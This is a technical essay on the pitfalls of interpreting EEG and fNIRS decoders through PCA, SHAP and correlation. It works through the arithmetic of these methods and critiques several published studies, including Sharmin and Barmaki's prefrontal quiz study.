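Reversing the sign of every loading in a component gives an equally valid solution, and different programs may choose different signs. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example of PCA on nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, all the loadings in the first component have the same sign, so it represents overall size, but the large teeth happen to be on the left of the plot. A positive loading therefore doesn't mean that a channel becomes more active during a task. The signs have meaning only relative to each other within a component. For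 example, two channels with opposite signs move in opposite directions along that component.

Equal eigenvalues are a more serious problem, because any rotation of their two components gives another pair that is equally good, as *Seven confluence principles* notes in a study of atomic charges. With two channels, this happens when their correlation r is 0. If r is 0.02 in one session and −0.02 in the next, the first component changes from the sum of the channels to their difference, although the recordings are practically the same.

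Tied eigenvalues are easy to produce with more channels. Suppose every pair of 16 forehead channels correlates at 0.6 because the channels share a single signal, for instance from changes in blood pressure. The first component weights all the channels equally and has an eigenvalue of 10, or 62.5 percent of the variance. The other fifteen components each have an eigenvalue of 0.4. In a real sample these fifteen eigenvalues would differ slightly, and software would list the components in order with definite loadings, but chance would determine both the order and the loadings.

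Climate researchers, who apply PCA to maps of air pressure and compare the resulting patterns between simulations, have measured how often components with nearly equal variance swap places. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues examined two South Pacific patterns whose shares of the variance differ by only about one percentage point in observation-based data. Across 17 climate models, the two patterns swapped places in anywhere from 0 to 93 percent of a model's runs, and in more than half the runs for 12 of the models. Shields and colleagues warn that these rates depend heavily on how one samples the runs.

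North's rule of thumb is a recommended check for whether neighbouring eigenvalues are distinguishable. It puts the sampling error of an eigenvalue at about λ√(2/N) for N independent samples. With 200 samples, an eigenvalue of 1.5 has an error of about 0.15, so a neighbour at 1.4 is too close to distinguish from it. Rows in a data file are not independent samples, though, because an fNIRS device that records ten values a second produces many rows during one slow rise and fall in blood oxygen.

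If a study recomputes PCA for each person or training split, "component 2" may be a different mixture of channels each time. Averaging its attributions across splits would then combine attributions for different mixtures. The study can avoid this by mapping the attributions back to channels within each split before averaging.

### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce orderly patterns that don't correspond to any process in the data. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's demonstration that PCA yields oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth in time or space, or shifted in time relative to one another.

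Three channels in a row are enough to show the effect of spatial smoothness. If neighbours correlate at 0.8 and the two end channels at 0.64, so that correlation falls with distance, the components are as follows.

| Component | Left | Middle | Right | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.80 | 0.43 | 5% |

In the first component, all the channels have loadings of the same sign. In the second, the left and right channels have opposite signs, and in the third, the middle channels have the opposite sign to those at the ends. The left-right contrast appears even though the correlations are the same on both sides and nothing in the example makes one side oppose the other. On a map, it could easily be mistaken for a finding about the two sides of the brain. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for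 classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the general result that the components correspond to waves of different lengths in physical systems on a regular grid where every position is statistically alike.

Smoothness in time has a similar effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied random walks whose steps have no preferred direction. They proved that for a long walk in very many dimensions, the score of the k-th component follows a cosine over time, with k half-cycles from start to finish, and the component explains a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is about 60 percent for the first component. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. A dominant first component with a smooth time course can therefore arise by chance. The 60 percent figure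 doesn't carry over to PCA on channels, though, because the proof assumes far more dimensions than steps, whereas a 16-channel recording has far more time points than channels.

Geneticists have the same problem with geographical maps of principal components. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) explains that neighbouring populations tend to be genetically similar, and that this alone creates periodic shapes on the maps, which researchers can mistake for traces of particular migrations. Frichot and colleagues build the dependence on distance into the model, so that only the remaining pattern needs another explanation.

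Some wave-like components reflect real structure. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) considers whether those in its own analysis of a network trained on nuclear physics are phantom oscillations, which smoothness in the data can produce. Phantom oscillations typically have one frequency per component, with lower frequencies explaining more variance. The network's components included a split between even and odd numbers of protons, which smoothness would not produce. A brain researcher could run a similar check by generating artificial recordings with the same smoothness but no task signal, and comparing their components with those of the real recordings.

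Such a check would be useful before naming a component after a place. *Changes in aperiodic (1/f slope) activity during a picture-word interference task* names five EEG components after the scalp regions where they peak: occipital, frontal, central, left temporal and right temporal. These labels are reasonable for groups of electrodes that vary together, but a good match between a component's map and an expected brain region would be weaker evidence of a source there than it seems. Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) caution in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging* that smooth brain maps can correlate at around 0.5 even with little anatomical overlap.

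### Carrying attributions back to channels

For a linear decoder, the way back from components to channels is exact. Let bₖ be the decoder's weight for component k and aⱼₖ the loading of channel j in that component. The decoder's weight for channel j is then

wⱼ = Σ bₖ aⱼₖ

where the sum runs over all the components the decoder uses. Reversing the sign of a component reverses both bₖ and aⱼₖ, so the arbitrary signs cancel out.

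A channel's weight is the sum of its loadings, each multiplied by the decoder's weight for that component, and the products must keep their signs until they are summed. If a decoder with two channels outputs the sum of the two components, and channel 1 has a loading of 0.71 in both, its weight is 1.41. Channel 2 has loadings of 0.71 and −0.71, so its weight is 0. Adding the absolute values of the products would give 1.41 for both channels, and a map made that way would colour channel 2 even though changing it has no effect on the output.

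SHAP values need one more step, because a component's SHAP value already includes its score. Suppose the channels read 1 and 2 on some trial and the background average is zero. The component scores are 2.12 and −0.71, and because both weights are 1, these are also the SHAP values. Multiplying them by the loadings and adding gives 1 for channel 1 and 2 for channel 2, which are the original readings, so the calculation has just undone the PCA.

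The correct method divides each component's SHAP value among the channels in proportion to what each contributed to that component's score. Channel 1 gets 0.71 from each component, a total of 1.41. Channel 2 gets 1.41 from the first component and −1.41 from the second, a total of 0. If the background average is not zero, the same division applies to differences from that average.

Readers cannot work out each channel's contribution from a published ranking of components by average absolute SHAP value, because the averaging removes the signs and trial-by-trial scores that the calculation requires.

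Discarding components also restricts how the decoder can weight the channels. If it receives only the sum component, it must weight the two channels equally. Equal attributions would then describe the decoder correctly, but they would not show which channel is informative, because the equality comes from the PCA.

### When the network is nonlinear

A nonlinear network has no fixed weight for each component. The formula for wⱼ still holds for gradients if bₖ is replaced by the slope of the output with respect to component k, but that slope changes from trial to trial. The formula therefore gives each channel a signed gradient on each trial, but no single set of channel weights describes the whole decoder.

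Carrying SHAP values back from components to channels can fail even on a single trial. The previous section described a unit that outputs a − b when the result is positive and zero otherwise. This equals 1.41 times the difference component, cut off at zero. With a = 2, b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 1, and the difference component receives all of it. Dividing this in proportion gives 2 to a and −1 to b, the same inexact split that DeepSHAP produced, instead of 1.5 and −0.5. The component's SHAP value comes from comparing the trial with a single alternative, in which the whole component is absent. The channel values also depend on the outputs when only a or only b is absent, which can't be recovered from the component's value.

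Standardising and PCA are fixed linear operations, so a researcher can add them to the front of the network as an extra layer and compute SHAP values for the original channels. The background set then consists of channel recordings, and the researcher doesn't need to convert SHAP values for components back to channels.

### Adding up loadings by region

Some studies group the channels by region and sum the absolute loadings in each region to determine which one dominates a component. These sums grow with the number of channels in the region. If a component weights 16 channels equally, each has an absolute loading of 0.25, so a region with ten of the channels totals 2.5 and a region with six totals 1.5. The mean absolute loading per channel is 0.25 in both regions, which correctly shows that neither dominates.

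The sum of a component's absolute loadings also has an upper limit. Because the squared loadings add up to 1, the sum is largest when all n loadings have the same size, 1/√n, which gives a total of √n. The total is therefore at most 4 for sixteen channels, and at most √m for a region of m channels, or 2.45 for a region of six. A component confined entirely to those six channels would have a smaller regional total than the 2.5 that the ten-channel region gets from a component with no regional preference, whose loadings all have size 1/4.

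Readers can use the limit to check published numbers quickly. Sharmin and Barmaki, for example, report totals of 6.99 and 5.36 for two prefrontal regions in a single component of their sixteen channels. Loadings rescaled by √λ can have larger totals, up to √(λn). The second component can explain at most half the variance, so with 16 channels its eigenvalue is at most 8 and its rescaled loadings can total at most about 11.3 across all regions.

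## Tracing internal features back to channels by correlation

The formulas that convert component attributions into channel attributions work when the components are the decoder's inputs. Some researchers instead attribute the prediction to latent features inside the network. These features have no loadings, so the researchers label each one by what it correlates with.

The first step is to cut the network at one layer and compute SHAP values for that layer's activations, as Sharmin and Barmaki did for their recurrent units. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* proves that DeepSHAP attributions add up to the same total at every layer.

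The researchers correlate each highly ranked feature, across many recordings, with quantities they already understand, such as principal components, the strength of a brain rhythm or the amount of tissue in a brain region. They name each feature after the quantity it matches best. If an important feature matches component 2, they conclude that the decoder relies on component 2, and therefore on the channels with large loadings in it. This conclusion can be wrong even if every SHAP value and correlation is exact.

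### Two important features that cancel out

Suppose a layer has two latent features, h₁ = z₂ + z₅ and h₂ = z₂, where z₂ and z₅ are the scores of two principal components. The layers above subtract one feature from the other:

output = h₁ − h₂ = z₅

The output does not depend on component 2, because any change in z₂ moves both features equally and the subtraction removes it.

On a trial with z₂ = 3 and z₅ = 1, the features are h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, and the output is 1. The part of the network above the cut is linear, so with background averages of zero, the SHAP values are 4 for h₁ and −3 for h₂. Both are much larger in magnitude than their sum, which is the output.

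Earlier components vary more, so let component 2 have a standard deviation of 2 and component 5 a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow normal distributions, a large set of trials gives these results:

| | Average absolute SHAP value | Correlation with component 2 | Correlation with component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| h₂ | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Output | – | 0 | 1.00 |

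A researcher using this method would find two important features, label both as component 2, and colour the map to show the channels that dominate that component. Component 5, the only one that affects the output, would not appear on the map.

Training can favor such pairs. If component 2 is muscle noise that has leaked into h₁, then to subtract the noise the network needs a second feature that measures it. The decoder in the jaw tension example did the same with two electrodes.

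Another network might compute h₁ = z₅ directly and leave h₂ at zero. It would give the same output for every recording, but the method would identify component 5 instead. The component it identifies therefore depends partly on how training happened to arrange the hidden layer.

### Why correlations do not chain

Going from a feature to a component and then to a channel also means combining two correlations. Let A be the feature, B the component and C the channel, all standardised. A consists of a part that follows B and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with B. C has a similar remainder f:

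A = r(A,B) B + √(1 − r(A,B)²) e

C = r(B,C) B + √(1 − r(B,C)²) f

The correlation between A and C is therefore r(A,B) r(B,C), plus the product of the two square roots and the correlation between e and f. That last correlation is unknown and can be anything from −1 to 1, so r(A,C) lies within

r(A,B) r(B,C) ± √((1 − r(A,B)²)(1 − r(B,C)²))

If the feature correlates with the component at 0.67 and the component with the channel at 0.70, the feature's correlation with the channel can be anywhere within 0.53 of their product, 0.47, which is a range from −0.06 to nearly 1. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. If the two are equal, each must be above about 0.71. Longer chains guarantee even less. With three links of 0.8 each, the overall correlation can be as low as −0.35.

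In the example above, the output correlates with h₁ at 0.45, and h₁ correlates with component 2 at 0.89. Given these two values, the correlation between the output and component 2 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and it is actually 0.

Anyone who has the recordings can skip the chain and correlate the feature with each channel directly. This measures the correlation but doesn't show whether another feature cancels the channel's effect.

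It also helps to report a feature's correlations with all the components. Because principal components are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations add up to R², the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression on all the components would explain. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for 45 percent of the variance, so a second component could correlate with the feature just as strongly. If the total is well below 1, much of the feature's variance reflects something else, such as a nonlinear combination of components or, in a recurrent network, the influence of earlier time steps.

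A unit can correlate fairly strongly with its best-matching component without any training. If a unit sums twelve equally variable components with random weights, it will usually correlate at 0.5 or more with at least one of them. Real components differ greatly in variance, so a random mixture mostly follows the first few. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the matching occurs without training.

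### Matches that arise by chance

Correlating 20 features with 12 components takes 240 tests. If nothing were related, about 12 of those tests would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold, so researchers need to correct for the number of tests.

This correction does not help if the individual p-values are wrong. They often are for smooth signals, because the standard test assumes independent samples. In a simple model of two unrelated series, where each value has correlation a with the one before it, N samples count as only about N(1 − a²)/(1 + a²) independent ones. An fNIRS recording with ten samples a second might have a = 0.99, so 1,000 samples would count as about 10. Correlations of 0.3 between unrelated series would then be common, but the standard test would treat anything above about 0.06 as significant. Features from recurrent layers are particularly likely to have this problem,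 because each value builds on the previous one.

One remedy is to pair each feature with component scores from a different recording, where no real relationship can exist, and repeat the pairing many times. A genuine match should have a stronger correlation than nearly all of these mismatched pairs.

### Naming the features of a depression classifier

*E-MDD* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP values and correlations to explain a classifier that distinguishes people with major depression from healthy controls. The data were 19-channel EEG recordings from 58 people resting with their eyes closed. EEGPT, a foundation model with frozen weights, turned each four-second segment of EEG into 512 latent features. A small network then predicted the diagnosis from these features and 20 conventional EEG measures. It was right for 14 of the 17 people in the test group.

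They ran DeepSHAP on the small network, using four pieces of EEG from each of the other 41 people as the background set. They averaged the absolute SHAP values within each person before averaging across people, which kept long recordings from dominating. Two other attribution methods ranked the 512 features almost identically (rank correlations between methods of 0.95 to 0.99). The importance ranking therefore looks stable, but this agreement does not show what the features represent.

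Huang and colleagues named the features using eight biomarkers. Five were the power in the standard frequency bands (delta, theta, alpha, beta and gamma, from slowest to fastest), and three were differences between the left and right sides of the head. They reduced each feature and biomarker to one value per person, which avoids the problem of smooth signals, and then correlated the features with the biomarkers across the 35 people who passed a quality check.

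Of the 4,096 feature-biomarker pairs tested, 1,140 remained significant after a correction designed to keep false positives to about 5 percent of the accepted pairs. That is more than two biomarkers per feature on average, so a significant match does little to distinguish one feature from another. With 35 people, a correlation of about 0.41 was enough to pass, which means the feature and the biomarker share 17 percent of their variance.

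The 35 people included both patients and controls, and mixing the two groups can itself create correlations. If a feature and a biomarker each correlate with the diagnosis at 0.6, they will correlate with each other at 0.36 even if they are unrelated within each group. Calculating the correlations separately for each group would remove this effect.

Huang and colleagues scored the 1,140 pairs and kept 20. The score gave 35 percent of the weight to the feature's SHAP importance, 30 percent to the strength of the correlation, and 20 and 15 percent to how much the biomarker and the feature, respectively, differed between patients and controls. The last two terms favoured pairs whose correlation the group difference could have produced. Huang and colleagues first took the two best pairs for each biomarker, or all of them if there were fewer, and then filled the remaining places with at most three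 pairs per biomarker. This rule guarantees coverage of all five frequency bands as long as each band has one significant pair, but the paper presents that coverage as a finding.

The strongest of the 20 correlations was 0.87, between feature 219 and theta power, and the weakest was 0.43. Feature 219 also correlated with gamma power, at 0.64, and feature 259 correlated with both theta (0.73) and gamma (0.63). Given feature 219's two correlations, theta and gamma power must themselves correlate at 0.19 or more across these people. If the biomarkers measure absolute power, one possible reason is that some people's signals are stronger at every frequency, for instance because their skulls are thinner. In that case, it would be misleading to call feature 219 a "theta feature".

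A language model then wrote a short explanation of each person's result, based on the prediction, the person's biomarkers and the feature–biomarker pairs. These explanations received an overall faithfulness score of 95.5 out of 100, based on five checks:

- agreement with the classifier's decision (100)
- reference to the important latent features (79.4)
- correct names and values for the supplied biomarkers (100)
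- correct direction of the changes (100)
- a traceable path from the prediction through the latent features to the biomarkers (95.9)

The score measures how well the text matches the evidence given to the language model, but not whether that evidence is correct. If a typing error had linked feature 219 to beta power instead of theta, an explanation that repeated the error would have scored just as well.

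The comparisons in the paper have the same limitation. Removing the step that pairs features with biomarkers lowered the score to 85, and replacing the specialised prompt with a general one lowered it to 40. Both drops are unsurprising, since the language model cannot cite pairs that it did not receive. (The paper gives the full system a score of 100 in the first comparison and 95.5 in the second.)

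The 20 conventional measures can be interpreted more directly, because they already have names and their SHAP values need no correlations. With these measures, the classifier identified eight of the nine patients in the test group instead of two, but it also misclassified two of the eight controls instead of none.

### Correlating features with brain regions

Gorriz and colleagues used MRI scans to correlate latent features with brain anatomy. Each value in an MRI scan corresponds to a known location in the brain, so they didn't have to work out which tissue a sensor's signal came from, only how to interpret the correlations.

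In one study, researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on 818 gray matter images from people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The compressed version still had 311,296 numbers per person, so they reduced it to a few dimensions with PCA and three other methods. They then correlated each dimension with the average gray matter in each of 116 brain regions.

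In a sample of 300 people, they point out, a correlation of just over 0.11 is already statistically significant, even though it explains only about 1 percent of the variance. They therefore added two safeguards. Statistical agnostic regression takes the size of an effect and the number of comparisons into account before accepting a correlation. The other safeguard estimates how often a simple classifier based on a feature and a region would misclassify people in the wider population. To the error rate observed in the sample it adds a margin, typically of the form

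√( C log(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of people, δ is the accepted risk that the true error exceeds the limit, and C is larger for more complex classifiers. A region counts only if the error rate plus the margin is below 50 percent, the chance level for two groups. With 300 people, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 7 percentage points, so the observed error must be below 43 percent.

Even by this standard, the first two principal components were linked to all 116 regions in the comparison between healthy people and those with Alzheimer's disease. Links to every region don't help to locate anything, and a general loss of gray matter could produce them. In the comparison with mild cognitive impairment, PCA identified no significant regions. Partial least squares, which uses the diagnoses to choose its dimensions, identified all 116 as significant in every comparison, which Gorriz and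 colleagues attribute to overfitting.

Their SHAP analysis explains a different model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They trained one forest for each diagnostic group to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error from the gray matter in the 116 regions. A region with a high SHAP value helps the forest predict how badly the autoencoder will reconstruct a person's scan. The latent features may not represent that region well, and it may not distinguish patients from healthy people.

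The paper's correlation table lists nine regions and its SHAP table lists 24. Only three appear in both: the left and right middle frontal gyrus and a part of the right cerebellum. Random selections of nine and 24 from 116 regions would share about two, so the tables do not support the paper's claim that the regions with the highest correlations correspond closely to those with the highest SHAP values.

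The rankings also differed for people whose mild cognitive impairment later progressed to Alzheimer's disease. Correcting the correlations raised the rank of several regions associated with Alzheimer's, whereas SHAP gave the main regions involved in neurodegeneration clearly less importance. Gorriz and colleagues explain that SHAP adjusts for overlap between regions, so it can drop a region whose information is also available from others. The two analyses also measure different things, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

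### Following the signal through the network

Researchers who have the whole network can trace a latent feature to the input without correlations, because the lower layers specify exactly how the network computes that feature. The method in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* divides each feature's attribution among the inputs in proportion to how much each input changed the feature, then sums each input's signed shares. On the trial with z₂ = 3 and z₅ = 1, the attribution of 4 for h₁ splits into 3 for component 2 and 1 for component 5. The −3 for h₂ goes entirely to component 2. The totals are 0 for component 2 and 1 for component 5, which is correct.

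The paper demonstrates the benefit with a simulated bank whose model assesses loan applicants partly by a fraud score and a credit score, each from another company's model. SHAP values for the bank's model rank both scores as very important but don't show applicants what the scores are based on. Carrying the attributions through all three models identifies specific facts, such as the age of an applicant's oldest account and the time since the last missed payment. Because the method is approximate, the paper recommends it more for debugging and finding leads than for high-stakes decisions.

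Tracing each feature separately can still mislead. *Siam-ALS* (2026) describes a network that condenses EEG and eye-tracking data into 64 features to detect ALS, a disease of the motor neurons. SHAP and five other methods rank the features, and gradients then trace individual features back to EEG channels and moments in time. The gradients pass through the network's real lower layers, but separate maps for h₁ and h₂ would both highlight component 2 and hide the cancellation. Revealing it requires multiplying each feature's gradients by that feature's effect on the output and adding the signed results. The study's main dataset also includes only six people with ALS, so some features may reflect peculiarities of those individuals.

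Attributions can be converted into frequency bands without correlations too. Any recording is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, use this to convert attributions for time points into attributions for waves:

attribution of wave i = zᵢ Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ (attribution of time point j) / xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the signal at time point j, zᵢ is the size of wave i in the recording, and Wⱼᵢ is the height of that wave at time j when its size is 1. The method was tested on 400 simulated recordings in four classes, each defined by a frequency band. Across five networks and up to four attribution methods, the correct band received the highest attribution in 94 to 100 percent of cases. Recovering where in the brain the simulated signals came from was much less successful. In a depression classifier, the method would estimate how much theta activity contributed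 to a prediction, without the need to find a "theta feature" first.

### Changing a feature or the recording

Another option is to change a latent feature and see how the output changes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared this with correlation-based methods in language models. They studied features from sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time.

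They prove that observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. The problem arises when an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never varied in the data. For example, if two features always have the same value, the data cannot show whether the output depends on the first, the second or both, and so cannot show what changing only one would do.

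When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, while a regression on observed activations did so in only 17 to 35 percent. The regression probably did worse than chance in part because it used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier positions. These percentages may not carry over to EEG decoders, but the proof does not depend on the type of data.

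Researchers can also change the recording itself, but the changes they compare should be equal in size. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, removed the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) from EEG and measured how much the latent features changed. Across 27 combinations of network, dataset and layer, removing alpha had on average 7.33 times the effect of removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. But alpha waves are much stronger, so removing them also changes the recording more. When the two changes were matched in size, the ratio fell to 1.42, and in eight of the 27 combinations alpha no longer had the larger effect.

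They also selected the features that had responded most specifically to the removal of alpha in a separate test, which did not use this matching. On unaltered recordings, these features had an average correlation of only −0.07 with alpha power. Their average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for similar features outside the group. So a feature can respond to the removal of a rhythm without rising and falling with the rhythm's strength, and a search for correlations would probably miss it.

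### When correlation is still useful

Correlation is often the only way to relate latent features to quantities outside the network's input, such as heart rate, eye position or a questionnaire score. Attribution methods cannot assign importance to a signal the network never received. If an important latent feature correlates strongly with a separate recording of eye movements, the decoder may be relying on them.

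Correlation-type methods can also show what information a layer contains. *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal* (2026) uses linear regression to reconstruct the power of narrow frequency bands from a network's activations. In one dataset, the reconstruction at electrode C3 had an R² of about 0.8 for 10 to 12 Hz but less than 0.6 for 8 to 10 Hz, while at Cz the reconstruction was better for the lower band. The paper compares two network designs this way and concludes that both retained the same information about band power. This is a reasonable use of the method because the conclusion is only about what the layer contains, and later layers may ignore some of that information.

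Correlations can help researchers choose what to test. The correlation of 0.87 between feature 219 and theta power is a good reason to filter theta activity out of the recordings and see whether the feature and the predicted diagnosis change. As a control, they would need to make an equally large change in another frequency band.

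## A worked case: the prefrontal fNIRS study of quiz performance

Sharmin and Barmaki recorded fNIRS from 16 people playing a quiz game about graphs, in the mathematical sense of points joined by lines. They trained a neural network to predict from the recording whether each answer was correct, then asked which brain region was most responsible for the predictions. In their analysis, the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the sides of the forehead, was more responsible than the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, their name for the area under the middle of the headband.

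They word this cautiously, writing that a latent feature's correlation with one component suggests the feature is "encoding task-relevant signals originating from LPFC", the lateral region. Their main aim was to estimate cognitive effort, and neither their abstract nor their conclusion names a region. But their analysis includes all four links from prediction to region, and they published enough numbers for readers to check most of those links.

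### From sixteen channels to eight features

Each person answered 16 questions, with up to 30 seconds for each, which gave 256 answers in total. The headband measured oxygenated hemoglobin in 16 channels, ten times a second. Sharmin and Barmaki kept the first 200 readings per question, because people often answered within 20 seconds. They then standardised the data and reduced the 16 channels to 12 principal components.

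The CNN-GRU network has a convolutional layer followed by a recurrent layer of eight units. It receives 12 component scores per answer as a single time step, so each of its 32 convolutional filters computes only a weighted sum of those scores.

Sharmin and Barmaki chose the recurrent layer to capture changes over the 30 seconds of a question, but a single time step contains no such changes. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) updates its value h at each step by mixing the previous value with a new candidate:

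h = z × (previous value) + (1 − z) × (candidate)

The unit also computes z, a number between 0 and 1. The previous value starts at zero, so after one step h is (1 − z) times the candidate, and both z and the candidate depend only on the 12 scores.

The eight latent features are therefore fixed functions of the 12 components, so there was no need to link them to the components by correlation. The 12 components form only 4,096 possible groups, so their SHAP values can be calculated by evaluating every group. With the standardising and PCA added as a first layer, the same calculation would work for the 16 channels.

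### How well the decoder predicts

SHAP values describe what a decoder's output depends on, so they are relevant to quiz performance only if the decoder can predict it. Sharmin and Barmaki report an accuracy of 73.08 percent, a precision of 73.81 percent (the share of answers labelled "correct" that were correct) and a recall of 91.18 percent (the share of correct answers that the decoder labelled "correct").

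They do not give the underlying counts, but all three percentages fit a test set of 52 answers:

| | Decoder said "correct" | Decoder said "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was correct | 31 | 3 | 34 |
| Answer was wrong | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Total | 42 | 10 | 52 |

The decoder is right on 38 of 52 answers. A program that ignored the recordings and always predicted "correct" would be right on 34, or 65.4 percent. The two differ on only ten answers, of which the decoder gets seven right and the program gets three. If each were equally likely to be right on those ten, a split at least this uneven would happen about 34 percent of the time, so the decoder's higher accuracy could easily be luck.

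The decoder may still have learned something. If it had picked its ten "wrong" answers at random, seven or more would have been truly wrong only about 1.4 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the test answers weren't used to choose the network. Sharmin and Barmaki tried 72 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They call the test set unseen, but they describe only a training set and a test set, so it is unclear which answers they used for validation.

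The size of the test set is also uncertain. The paper describes holding out three people, which would give 48 answers, 34 of them correct. No whole number of right predictions out of 48 gives an accuracy of 73.08 percent. If the precision and recall came from those 48 answers, the decoder would have been right on 34 of them, or 70.8 percent, the same score as always predicting "correct".

Each person answered 16 questions, so a test set of 52 answers must include only some of at least one person's answers. But 52 is 20 percent of 256, rounded up, and a sample of that size with the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full dataset would contain 34 right and 18 wrong, as in the table. The reported accuracy may therefore come from a random split of answers rather than people. If so, the network was tested on people it had also trained on, and it could have gained accuracy by recognising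 those who usually answered well.

The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 82.05 percent, but the counts in the table give 81.58 percent. A decoder that labelled 44 answers "correct" and was right about 32 of them would match the reported score. It would also have an accuracy of 38 out of 52, so the published figures may combine two runs.

Some of the comparison models seem to have had a different test set. A recurrent network that reads its input in both directions scored 66.18 percent, and a classifier trained on another network's features scored 58.82 percent. These scores match 45 and 40 out of 68. A test set of 68 could come from SMOTE, which Sharmin and Barmaki used to balance the classes by creating artificial wrong answers from real ones. Balancing the full dataset would give 168 answers of each kind, and 20 percent of those 336 answers is 68, rounded up.

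Sharmin and Barmaki say in one place that they balanced only the training set, but their list of processing steps has balancing before the split. If the comparison models were tested on a balanced set, always answering "correct" would score 50 percent there. A score of 66 percent would then be a larger improvement over the constant answer than the CNN-GRU's 73 percent. However, artificial answers that resemble training examples could also make the test easier. Sharmin and Barmaki found no statistically significant difference between the CNN-GRU and any other model.

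A companion paper, *Beyond Load* (Sharmin and Barmaki, 2025), gives a clearer picture of how well such models work on new people. It used a dataset with the same numbers of people, questions and correct answers, and describes splits that kept each person's answers together. It replaced the component scores with summaries such as each channel's mean and the correlations between channels. The best conventional classifier reached 67 percent accuracy, compared with 65.6 percent for always predicting "correct" on the full dataset, a difference of about four answers out of 256.

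The study's four deep networks scored between 60 and 65 percent, lower than always answering "correct" would, which the paper attributes to overfitting on a small dataset. The paper interprets the similar scores of its different classifiers as a sign that the recordings contain robust cognitive signals, but classifiers that nearly always choose the more common answer will also have similar scores. For example, a support vector machine using the channel summaries had an accuracy of 0.65, a precision of 0.43 and an F1 score of 0.52. Always answering "correct" would give almost exactly these values when the scores for the two classes are averaged with weights proportional to class size.

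Sharmin and Barmaki also point out that the effort measures calculated from predicted scores have a correlation of 0.99 with those calculated from actual scores. This is weak evidence for the decoder because each measure combines the quiz score with measured brain activity, which is identical in both versions. In addition, one of the 12 values of their efficiency measure is −32.65, while most of the others are between −1 and 1. With an outlier that large, the correlation would stay above 0.99 even if every prediction were off by as much as 1.

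### Whether component 2 is lateral

Sharmin and Barmaki began the regional part of their argument by adding up the channels' contributions to the second principal component, and got 6.99 for the lateral region and 5.36 for the ventromedial region. They concluded that the component reflects lateral activity.

*Beyond Load* assigns eight channels to the lateral region (1–4 and 13–16) and eight to the ventromedial region (5–12). The regional totals are therefore comparable, though they can mislead when one region has more channels. The lateral region has 56.6 percent of the sum and the ventromedial region has 43.4 percent.

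The unit of these totals is unclear, because their sum of 12.35 is above the limits worked out earlier for both unit-length and rescaled loadings. The totals may cover more than one component, or the loadings may have been multiplied by some other factor. If that factor was the same for every loading, the 56.6 percent share is still correct.

A share of 56.6 percent is close to an even split. If the 16 loadings were random draws from a normal distribution, nearly half of all components would be at least this uneven in either direction.

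Smoothness alone could also produce a lateral majority. Suppose the 16 channels sit in a row across the forehead, and the correlation between two channels falls by a fixed factor with each step between them. As in the earlier example with three channels, the second component is then a contrast between left and right, with loadings near zero in the middle. The eight outer channels have about 54 to 71 percent of the total absolute loading, depending on how quickly the correlation falls. The reported share is within that range, even though no part of the forehead has a special role in this example.

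Adding up absolute values also hides whether component 2 is such a contrast, which the signs of the 16 loadings would show. If it is, a decoder that relies on it responds to the difference between the left and right sides. A rise in activity on both sides at once would leave the component's score unchanged, so "lateral activity" would be a misleading name for it.

The region names come from the position of the headband. Sharmin, Koiler and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Engagement for STEM+C Education*, divided the same 16 channels into four groups of four from one side of the forehead to the other. They called the two middle groups "anteromedial" and combined them as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They did not use scans of the participants' brains to check what lay under the channels. According to *Beyond Load*, the light reaches about 1.2 centimetres deep and passes through the scalp,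 where changes in blood flow also affect the signal.

In that earlier study, twelve students learned about graphs from either a game or a video, and average oxygenated hemoglobin was higher in the lateral channels than in the middle ones in both groups. In the game group, the averages were 0.28 (standard deviation 0.56) for the lateral channels and 0.15 (standard deviation 0.30) for the middle ones. In the video group they were 0.12 and −1.21, but the middle channels had a standard deviation of 2.72 across only six people. Sharmin and colleagues call the work preliminary and report no statistically significant differences between the groups. Higher lateral averages also don't show that lateral activity distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because a region can be active throughout a quiz without its activity differing between the two.

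### From the important features to component 2

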